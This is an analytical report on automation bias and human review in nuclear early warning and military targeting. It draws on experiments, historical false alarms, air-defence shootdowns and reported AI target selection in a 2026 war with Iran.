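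To separate the two errors, an experimenter must know the right answer, control whether the advice is right, and record each person's initial answer before showing them the advice. Without that initial answer, the experimenter can't tell whether a person who ends up wrong followed bad advice or would have made the same mistake alone.

| First answer | Advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
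|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Algorithm aversion | Correct use |

How often people follow advice is a poor measure of how well they use it. Suppose a machine contradicts an officer 100 times and is right in 70 of those cases. An officer who always accepts the machine's recommendation makes 30 errors. An officer who accepts 70 recommendations at random will, on average, accept 21 of the 30 wrong ones and reject 21 of the 70 right ones, making 42 errors. The second officer follows the machine as often as it is right, but makes more errors because he or she cannot tell which recommendations to doubt.

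### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the aircraft's features hidden. In each round they gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer.

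The researchers randomly presented the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomised whether the advice was right. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

Reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell with experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and practical experience into one index, and estimated that people at the bottom switched their answer after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations, those in the middle after 25%, and those at the top after 16%. They compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. Harder rounds raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and the claim of extensive testing raised it by less than two points.

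The curve shows how often people switched, whether or not switching was a mistake. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that experienced people judged the advice better, or only that they were more stubborn. The top of the index also included few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

A more basic problem is that participants were bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who barely beats guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so much of the switching may have been sensible. A trained radar operator would have more reason to resist the advice.

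### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

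The cadets were better at resisting wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets switched after 8% of the algorithm's wrong recommendations (95% interval 4–12%), compared with 18% for the public (15–21%), after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and trust in AI.

The reported rates of rejecting correct advice were almost identical, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. That conclusion is doubtful because of how they seem to have counted rounds. The cadets' rate is a share of 516 rounds. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of algorithmic advice, about 524 rounds should have included such advice. The advice should have contradicted the cadet's first answer in only about half of those. The 516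 therefore appear to include rounds in which cadet and algorithm agreed from the start. If so, Kahn and colleagues may have counted cadets who were already right and kept their answer as rejecting correct advice, and the 44.4% greatly overstates the cadets' aversion.

The reason for the cadets' advantage is also unclear. West Point teaches its students about AI, but in the adjusted comparison a stronger AI background did not predict fewer errors. The cadets were Americans answering in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the academy had already selected all of them for admission. Training is a plausible cause, but the study's design cannot separate its effect from these other differences, and Kahn and colleagues do not settle the question.

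Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference. Relying more on a well-tested system is normally wise, but here the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. An officer who hears that a classifier passed its tests may likewise trust it on a missile type the tests didn't cover.

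### Whether a person and a machine beat either alone

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time and an officer 80%, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The classifier is right in 18 of those and the officer in eight. The pair's accuracy would be 98% if the officer resolved every disagreement correctly, but 85%, worse than the classifier alone, if the officer tossed a coin each time. To improve on the classifier, the officer has to resolve more than 18 of the 26 disagreements (about 69%) correctly.

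*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, such as classification. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than it when the AI alone was better.

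This implies that pairing an officer with a superior classifier could make a warning centre less accurate on average than using the classifier alone. But false alarms and missed attacks do very different amounts of harm, so an officer who stops false alarms might still be worth keeping despite some loss of accuracy elsewhere. An officer who can telephone a radar site also has evidence that an infrared classifier lacks, which should make disagreements easier to resolve than in an experiment where person and machine look at the same picture.

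### Explanations, confidence and delay

The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for its fusion software to show officers the reasons for a recommendation, but experiments on such explanations have had discouraging results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people received answers from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether its answer was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model also supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

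*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. People judged the answers more accurately when the wording reflected the model's internal confidence. This is the strongest argument for displaying confidence, but it depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which it may not be for an unfamiliar missile.

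Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had some participants decide first, made others wait for the recommendation, and showed it to others only on request. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. This is consistent with a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which, according to Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage users to verify outputs independently.

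On Blair's schedule, warning centre teams have about three minutes between the first detection and their statement of confidence, so a 30-second wait would use a sixth of that time. Asking officers to record their own judgement while the classifier is still processing would take less time. The aircraft experiments had this safeguard, because everyone answered before receiving advice. They may therefore understate automation bias in a centre where officers see the machine's score before making their own judgement.

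Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, would move the delay to the end of the process. They adopt a proposal by James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, to let a president order a strike that takes effect later and can be cancelled before then. A warning crew could then correct a mistaken report after its first few minutes. No experiment has tested how this policy would affect crews. The policy also carries a risk, because a delayed order goes ahead if the cancellation never arrives. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy might fake an attack and then cut communications, but they expect the extra time and alternative links to make a mistaken launch less likely.

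### The Nuclear Biscuit

The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt have studied how people acting as president respond to a missile warning. They used a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card that carries a president's launch codes. Participants sit at the president's desk, learn that missiles are approaching and have 15 minutes to respond. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021.

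The simulation makes concentration difficult. In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Borger (2021) describes people shouting through an earpiece and from screens while he tried to read three options on paper. The mildest option would kill at least five million people, and the most extensive up to 45 million.

Kütt told Borger that most participants chose an option that escalated the conflict and that very few declined to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, Riles says that two-thirds of participants launch, even when advisers warn that the alarm may be false. The researchers give no percentage in their seminar summary, published by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, but they argue that the results cast doubt on how rationally any president would decide during an incoming strike.

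The public accounts give no sample size for these claims. If, for example, 20 of 30 people launched, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 83%. Weiner and Kütt (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025) deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a research archive, with release delayed until December 2025, so other researchers should be able to check the count.

The two-thirds figure also doesn't measure how much the deadline mattered. Measuring that would require a comparison group that faced the same warning but had longer to decide, such as an hour, and no such group appears in the published descriptions. The noise, setting, advisers and options all affect participants at the same time as the deadline, so its effect can't be separated from theirs.

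The options people are shown probably influence what they choose. Weiner later ran a survey experiment in which some people could choose not to launch and others saw only strikes with different death tolls. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that more people declined to launch when that choice was listed. When it wasn't, some of those who picked the least deadly strike had apparently not thought of refusing them all.

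Adding a worse option can make people more willing to support a nuclear strike. Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues asked Americans about a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save American troops. Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose when it was offered beside one that would kill two million, even among people who had rejected a strike when it was the only one offered. Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, thinks that just listing options can raise the chance of nuclear use. These were surveys of the public with no time limit, so the effect does not require time pressure. Software that drafts a president's list of options could unintentionally have the same effect.

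The Biscuit shows people choosing to launch on a warning that might be false. It does not test whether they would have treated a machine's assessment differently from an officer's.

### Threats that remove the human decision

A government might even see an advantage in taking people out of the decision. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether an automated nuclear launch system makes a threat more persuasive. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon in response, and in another an AI system would launch it automatically. The participants received no automated advice, and the study has no bearing on the accuracy of a warning tool.

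The first study used 800 members of the British public, and the last used 117 Members of Parliament. The table shows how the automated threat changed their answers, compared with the threat under Putin's control.

| Measure | Public, first study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO ignores the warning | 12.3 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
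| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |
| Opposition to ignoring the warning | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale |

People in the first study were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision in place of Putin. A second study, of about 1,060 members of the public, left out that statement. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant. The MPs' support for defying him was about nine percentage points lower under the automated threat, even though they thought nuclear use was hardly more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less certain about a machine, or thought that backing down to one would be easier to justify to voters.

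The incentive to automate therefore looks real but modest, and the scenario makes it look larger than it would be in practice. Participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of that. The MPs' answers about accidents also matter, because politicians who see no extra danger in automated launch may not demand much evidence about an automated warning.

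### What carries over to a warning crew

Warning officers are trained for their task, while the survey participants had learned it minutes earlier. But experts can also follow wrong automated advice. In a small flight-simulator study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots a false engine-fire alert that their other instruments contradicted. All the pilots who encountered it shut the engine down, and many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there.

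Working in a team may do little to prevent errors in using automated advice. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with individuals on a simulated flying task. The pairs were just as likely as individuals to follow wrong directives and to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second. The participants were students, and a missile-warning conference has an advantage over two people in one cockpit because it can bring in someone at another site who is looking at a different sensor. Two officers reading the same fused score would be much more like the pairs in the experiment.

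The rarity of attacks is the hardest condition to reproduce in experiments. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a warning tool might be right for years before its first serious error. Research that Kahn and colleagues review found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Falcone and colleagues expect the same in early warning, where a long run of correct "no attack" reports could make operators overconfident in the software. Even without automated advice, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) reports that volunteers missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images, but 30% when they appeared in one image in 100.

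Alerts may have the opposite effect on a crew. Operators who see 1,200 false tracks for every real launch have learned to doubt what the software flags. A filter that removed most of those tracks would give them less practice at doubting alerts, and each remaining alert would look more serious.

The effect of the stakes is uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more important. But in a warning centre, a cautious operator could either question the alert or pass it to a superior in case it is real. No survey can recreate that choice, so the cadets' 8% is not a sound estimate for a real crew.

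### Whether a human check is enough

The experiments do not support strong confidence in human review as a safeguard against automated mistakes. Defenders of automation often rely on that safeguard when they argue that such mistakes are tolerable, and several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that software sends an officer one false alert a year and the officer accepts wrong alerts 8.3% of the time, the rate at which the cadets switched after wrong advice. The officer would accept a false alert about once every 12 years. If a second officer with the same error rate judged each alert independently, both would accept a false one about once every 145 years. If the second officer simply accepted whatever the first had accepted, the interval would remain about 12 years.

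The reviewer also needs the means to disagree with the software. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning, and whose new software no longer shows him the raw sensor data. He suspects an error but cannot check for one, so although he is part of the warning chain, he can add almost nothing to the software's assessment.

Those who favour human review can reply that this is a badly designed job, and that training and design can make the check work. Some evidence supports them. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, training reduced one kind of error in the Skitka experiment, and forcing people to think first reduced reliance on bad advice. These results make a human check more promising than the sergeant's case suggests, but the check still needs testing, because none of the experiments used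 a working warning crew and the training did not reduce errors of omission.

Commanders could run such a test in a simulator. They would mix wrong outputs, including failures to report an attack, into long stretches of correct ones, and record each officer's judgement before and after the machine's answer appears. If crews rejected about 300 false alerts without accepting any, the 3/n rule would show that they accept no more than 1% of them. Testing that many false alerts is feasible across many crews, provided that the trials vary enough to keep officers from learning the pattern. The test would need a separate count for attacks that the software misses.

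## The operating record: false alarms and automated identification

Nuclear early-warning crews have faced serious false alarms during real operations. Four of the best known occurred in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia between 1979 and 1995, and each time people rejected the warning before anyone launched a weapon. As far as is known, none of the systems used machine learning, but the alarms are evidence of which checks worked and how many minutes they took. Automated air defences have a worse record, because their crews sometimes fired at the wrong aircraft.

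### Four false alarms

| Date | Cause | What the system reported | What stopped the alarm | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | Simulated attack data entered the live warning system | A large Soviet attack from silos and submarines | Sensor sites had detected no launch | About 6 minutes |
| 3 and 6 June 1980, United States | A chip failed in equipment that sent NORAD's messages | Sudden missile counts such as 200 or 2,000 | Command posts showed different counts, and sensors had detected nothing | Minutes on 3 June; about 2 on 6 June |
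| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected off high clouds | One American ICBM, then four more | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it false | About 5 minutes |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | A Norwegian research rocket | A possible American submarine missile | Radar tracking showed that it was not heading for Russia | About 8 minutes |

In 1979 the false attack appeared on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's two command posts. Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. According to the National Security Archive, the source was software being tested that simulated a Soviet attack. A GAO report of May 1981 likewise says that test data accidentally entered the operational system. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong training tape,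 an account the Archive calls a distortion.

A simple check ended the alarm. As Marsh describes the procedure, NORAD's Missile Warning Center calls the individual sensor sites and asks whether they have detected a launch. Other staff compare the track with known objects in space and look for solar activity. Six minutes is quick for these checks, but would barely have been quick enough for a missile from a nearby submarine. Marsh assumes that such a missile would fly for 12 minutes and that crews would need at least three minutes to carry out a launch order, so the president would have to decide by minute nine. If the warning appeared at minute two and took six minutes to check, the president would have one minute left to decide.

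The false alarms of June 1980 began in the links between command posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages over the circuits that would carry a real warning, to show that the circuits worked. The messages had the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip changed some zeros to twos. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. When the fault returned on 6 June, staff ended their conference about two minutes after it began, although false counts kept appearing for several more minutes.

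GAO testified in 1985 that repairing the 46-cent chip and correcting the lax test procedures and test facilities had cost over $16 million. NORAD changed the format of its test messages and the error checks on outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command stopped raising its readiness based on a display alone and began waiting for NORAD's statement of confidence or for data directly from a sensor. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported on the alarms to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

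Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would keep false warnings under control, but also told him that such warnings were virtually inevitable. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* also discusses a secret letter from Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who had read about the 1979 alarm and called it "fraught with a tremendous danger". Brezhnev had reason to worry, since fighters had taken off in response to the false alarm.

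Petrov had less evidence to work with in 1983. By his account, the computer rated the reliability of its warning as "highest". He doubted the warning because he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and because he did not yet trust the new Soviet satellites. Ground radars had also detected nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because a real missile would still have been below their horizon. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false or did not pass it on.

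His main argument can be expressed with Bayes' rule. Suppose 1 in 100 American attacks would begin with as few as five missiles, while nearly every false alarm would look that small. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of attack by 100. For the hypothetical detector described earlier, the chance of attack after an alarm was 9% in calm times and 99% in a crisis. Seeing only five missiles would lower those chances to about 0.1% and 50%. September 1983 was a tense month, and Petrov's reasoning, though sound, would not have been enough to convince an officer who already expected war that the alarm was false.

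In 1995 Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising near Russia. The rocket had four stages and carried instruments to study the aurora, but it resembled an American Trident missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on, and he spoke to his military chiefs while the radar tracked the rocket out to sea. Geoffrey Forden, in *Reducing a Common Danger* (2001), argues that Russia's satellites also helped by showing that the United States had not launched a massive attack from its silos. Specialists still disagree about how close Yeltsin came to a decision.

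### Would a learned model have helped?

No one has replayed these alarms through a trained model, so the answers are counterfactual and rest on judgement.

A learned classifier would probably not have helped in 1979 and could have made the alarm worse. Its developers would have had to train it on simulated attacks, and the false data came from such a simulation. The classifier would probably have rated the data as a very convincing attack, and an officer might have taken that rating as independent confirmation. Software without machine learning would have exposed the mistake by tracing each track on the screen back to a sensor's own records.

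In 1980 a model that classified sensor data would have made no difference, because the error arose after NORAD had processed the data. A program trained on normal message traffic might have flagged counts that jumped from zero to 2,000. A simpler remedy is for the sending computer to calculate a short check number from the contents of each message, and for the receiving computer to repeat the calculation and reject any message that does not match. With a 16-bit check number, about 1 random error in 65,536 would go undetected, provided the sender calculates it before the message reaches the faulty part.

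The 1983 alarm is the strongest case for machine learning, because a classifier trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have learned to reject them. But the satellites had not been in service long and the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite was rare, so the archive might have held few or no similar examples. A classifier trained without them could have raised a false alarm with high confidence, as the existing software did. Soviet engineers later corrected the problem by comparing the warnings with those from a satellite in a different orbit, which removed the need to recognise every kind of glare.

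It would also have mattered whether the model advised Petrov or replaced him. A model trained on simulated attacks could have learned that first strikes are large and, like Petrov, judged the alarm false because it showed so few missiles. Its developers, perhaps without knowing it, would then have built a system that dismissed small attacks.

Whether machine learning would have helped with the Norwegian rocket depends on the tool. A classifier of radar tracks might have made things worse, because the rocket was larger than the ones Norway usually launched and could have matched a Trident better than anything else in the training data. A language model that compared launch notices with radar tracks would have helped if someone had given it the notice for this launch, but so would a shared list of planned launches on the radar crew's desk.

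### The conferences NORAD counted

Between the famous alarms, NORAD dealt with thousands of events that never became news. Hayes reproduces a table from Marsh's thesis that counts the conferences NORAD reported for seven years.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
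| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

In routine conferences, staff resolved the displays through normal surveillance. In evaluation conferences, duty officers at the command posts compared data to decide whether a threat was real. A threat assessment conference was the last step before a missile attack conference, which would bring in the president. By 1983 NORAD was holding about nine routine conferences a day and five evaluation conferences a week, but it had not held a threat assessment conference in three years.

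If threat assessment conferences had continued at two a year, the chance of none in three years would have been e^(−6), or about 0.25%. The fall was therefore probably real, but it does not prove that the equipment became more reliable. Marsh credits greater care throughout the system and also records a change in procedure. In the earlier cases, NORAD held the conference before a sensor site had confirmed the threat. By 1985, its commander would probably stop to look for a computer fault if the site reported nothing. A fault that appeared in the third column in 1980 might therefore have appeared only in the second in 1982.

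Marsh also states that the sites had no indication of a launch in any of the six cases, which seems too broad. Apparently, one conference followed a radar report of an old rocket body falling out of orbit in October 1979, and another followed a Soviet submarine's training launch in March 1980. Sensors had detected real objects both times. A better classifier might have helped in these two cases, but not with the computer faults.

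Hayes points out that no equivalent current data are public, although sensors now report far more events than in the 1980s. Outsiders therefore have no baseline for judging claims that new software has reduced false conferences. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses shows that some of the old checks survive. Sensor crews can read event data aloud to the warning centre if the data lines or computers fail, and a regional unit whose system keeps producing errors can shut down its links until someone fixes the problem.

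### What is missing from the record

Four alarms with four different causes are too few to estimate how often any one cause will recur. The American counts stop in 1983, and no comparable counts exist for the Soviet Union or any other nuclear state. The Soviet alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the 1990s, and the public account relies heavily on the memories of Petrov and his commander. Other alarms may still be secret, especially ones that would embarrass the people who built the system.

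Survivorship bias is harder to correct. If a false alarm had led to a large nuclear war, there might be no archive or historian to record it. A count of the alarms that ended in war will therefore tend to be zero, whether the checks were excellent or the officers were lucky. How each alarm ended is more informative than the count. NORAD's telephone calls to sensor sites were a repeatable procedure, but another officer in Petrov's place might have decided differently.

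The technology was also much older. Engineers could trace a false display to a bad chip or a test program on the wrong computer and explain exactly how it happened, whereas a learned model could fail without any broken part. The record is therefore weaker evidence about the error rates of modern classifiers than about the organisations around warning software, where someone can still connect a test system to a live one.

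The record contains no missed nuclear attack, but detections have been missed in conventional war. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the drone went undetected during an attack in which American and allied forces intercepted most of the incoming weapons. Nothing in that account suggests that AI was involved, but a system designed around ballistic missiles can miss a small, low-flying drone.

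### Automated identification under fire

Air-defence crews have minutes or less to identify an object, and they act on that identification. Official inquiries into three aircraft that American crews shot down by mistake make it possible to separate machine, display and human errors.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew identify and attack them. A Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. The airliner had been climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members had identified it as an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship.

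The system had therefore tracked the aircraft correctly, but its display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to compare successive numbers on a small panel to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The false identification probably occurred because an operator had left the transponder reader aimed at the airport where the airliner had taken off, and it picked up a military aircraft there. Fogarty attributed much of the rest to stress and to a crew that expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit. The captain had less than four minutes between learning that the aircraft was a possible threat and deciding to fire.

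Software that announced the aircraft was climbing could have alerted the crew to their mistake. The Vincennes incident is therefore evidence for some automation, although a crew that had already misread correct data might have dismissed the announcement too.

In the 2003 Iraq war, by contrast, Patriot crews accepted incorrect identifications from their system. Patriot is a ground-based system that can classify a target from its flight path and recommend or carry out an attack. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

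| Source of error | Vincennes, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | None found in the radar tracking | Software classified an aircraft as a missile |
| Display | Altitude was hard to read, and its trend harder | The screen showed the software's wrong label |
| People and organisation | Crew reported a descent and a fighter; no one caught the error | Crew trained on generic threats, without a full link to headquarters |

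The Tornado's own equipment also contributed. Its transponder for identifying itself to friendly forces had probably failed, so the Patriot crew received no answer to its query. The crew believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, Patriot missiles also destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile.

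In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force advising the Pentagon on Patriot's performance concluded that the system had operated too automatically for the conditions and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. It also described a base-rate problem. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, so the software had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, and Patriot engaged nine of them. If there were two million friendly observations, the two friendly aircraft lost amounted to one error in a million, but they also made up 18% of the 11 targets Patriot attacked.

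Both systems used rules written by engineers, so these cases don't show how often a learned classifier would err. They do show that one crew can reject correct data while another accepts a false label. This matters for nuclear warning because training officers to trust their software more would help prevent the first error but make the second more likely.

### AI in the 2026 Iran war

American forces used AI to analyse targets on a large scale in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* includes a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single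 picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated plans covering the direction of attack and the munitions.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier reports that Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The public figures do not include how many of these suggestions commanders accepted. Amnesty International USA noted critically that Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets, and that he referred to a human making the final decision.

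Judging whether people checked the suggestions too hastily requires knowing how much checking each target received, which the Pentagon has not published. The number of suggestions alone is not enough, because the time available for each one depends on how many people review them. In an eight-hour shift, 21 people could review 1,000 targets at ten minutes each, and 500 people could spend four hours on each.

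### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people died, including about 120 schoolchildren. Other counts are somewhat higher.

The main findings so far concern outdated intelligence. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and the Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because it had once been part of a neighbouring naval base. Satellite images show that a fence separated the school from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had playgrounds. The Decoder, citing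 the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's computer systems did not share data.

A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a partly different account in September. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission concluded that American forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had failed to verify it. It also found that they had acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime. This error is different from the old label on the building, although both could have contributed. The article mentions no finding about AI.

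The strongest claim that AI contributed to the Minab school strike comes from an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the review listed overreliance on AI among several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. The headline goes much further by naming only AI. Al-Ahed News' *Pentagon Report on Deadly Minab School Strike Delayed* also relays Bloomberg, but refers to "automated targeting systems". Both outlets are partisan, and neither account explains what the software did. Former military officials blamed people for feeding Maven stale data, in comments to Semafor that Military Times repeated.

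No published official finding attributes the strike to AI, and the available evidence fits several explanations. Maven might have copied the old label and proposed the school as a target, or officers might have taken it from an existing list without using software. AI might also have contributed indirectly, if it suggested targets so quickly that analysts had less time to check each site, or if commanders thought the software had already checked them. Better software might even have prevented the strike by comparing recent images with the label and flagging the playgrounds.

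To determine whether the machine, the display or the people were at fault, investigators would need a record of how the building got onto that day's target list and what the approving officer's screen showed, including whether it gave the age of the intelligence. A nuclear target list can also contain an outdated entry, and software that updates strike options in seconds could carry that entry into every option.

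The Pentagon may already have most of these answers. Lawmakers said that the investigating officer submitted an initial report in April and that Central Command, which ran the war, had held it since, according to KEYT. The Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final official account more than 120 days after the strike. Senior officials then planned to delay publication until after the November 2026 elections, according to Al-Ahed, citing Bloomberg.

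## What governments disclose and what experts judge

The missing final report on Minab concerns a conventional strike whose results anyone could see. Outsiders can observe less of nuclear warning systems, so most public knowledge of AI in them comes from commanders' speeches, laws, budgets and contracts. These sources can show what commanders intend, what governments are buying and what officials may do, but not how often the software is wrong. For instance, the development contract for the American false-track filter is public, but the filter's error rates in service are not.

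Measuring performance would require counts of false reports and missed launches, along with the conditions under which crews or testers recorded them. The closest thing to such a record is NORAD's published conference counts, which stop in 1983.

Expert judgement fills only part of the gaps in what governments disclose. Specialists with security clearances cannot publish what they have seen, and those without clearances mostly read the same speeches and laws as everyone else. So when several experts agree, they may all be relying on one general's testimony.

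### American statements and law

The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, its main public statement of nuclear policy at the time, did not mention AI. It promised only new technology for displaying information and analysing data. By October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, was arguing that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). He also wanted a human decision in the loop. That year he also wanted researchers to map the cascading risks and unintended pathways that AI could bring into nuclear decisions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*.

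In March 2025 Cotton told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Mishra and Reiner see the change since 2018 as a sign that integration is gaining momentum. The change is strong evidence of intention, but Cotton also testified that the command needed data scientists and advanced computing platforms, and he spoke of bridging a gap before AI could enter the nuclear systems. Much of the work apparently still had to be done.

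Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued to emphasise technology. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll, opening the command's annual Deterrence Symposium in 2026, listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the Pentagon's current tasks. He listed them as separate tasks, so the remark is not evidence that AI is going into NC3.

Experts disagree about how much AI nuclear warning and command systems already use. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures. That same month, Mishra and Reiner described narrow AI tools already supporting detection, maintenance and operator training, and the Federation's memo also places simple forms of AI in early-warning sensors. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as AI. Mishra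 and Reiner include rule-based launch detection, and by that definition American early-warning systems have used AI for decades.

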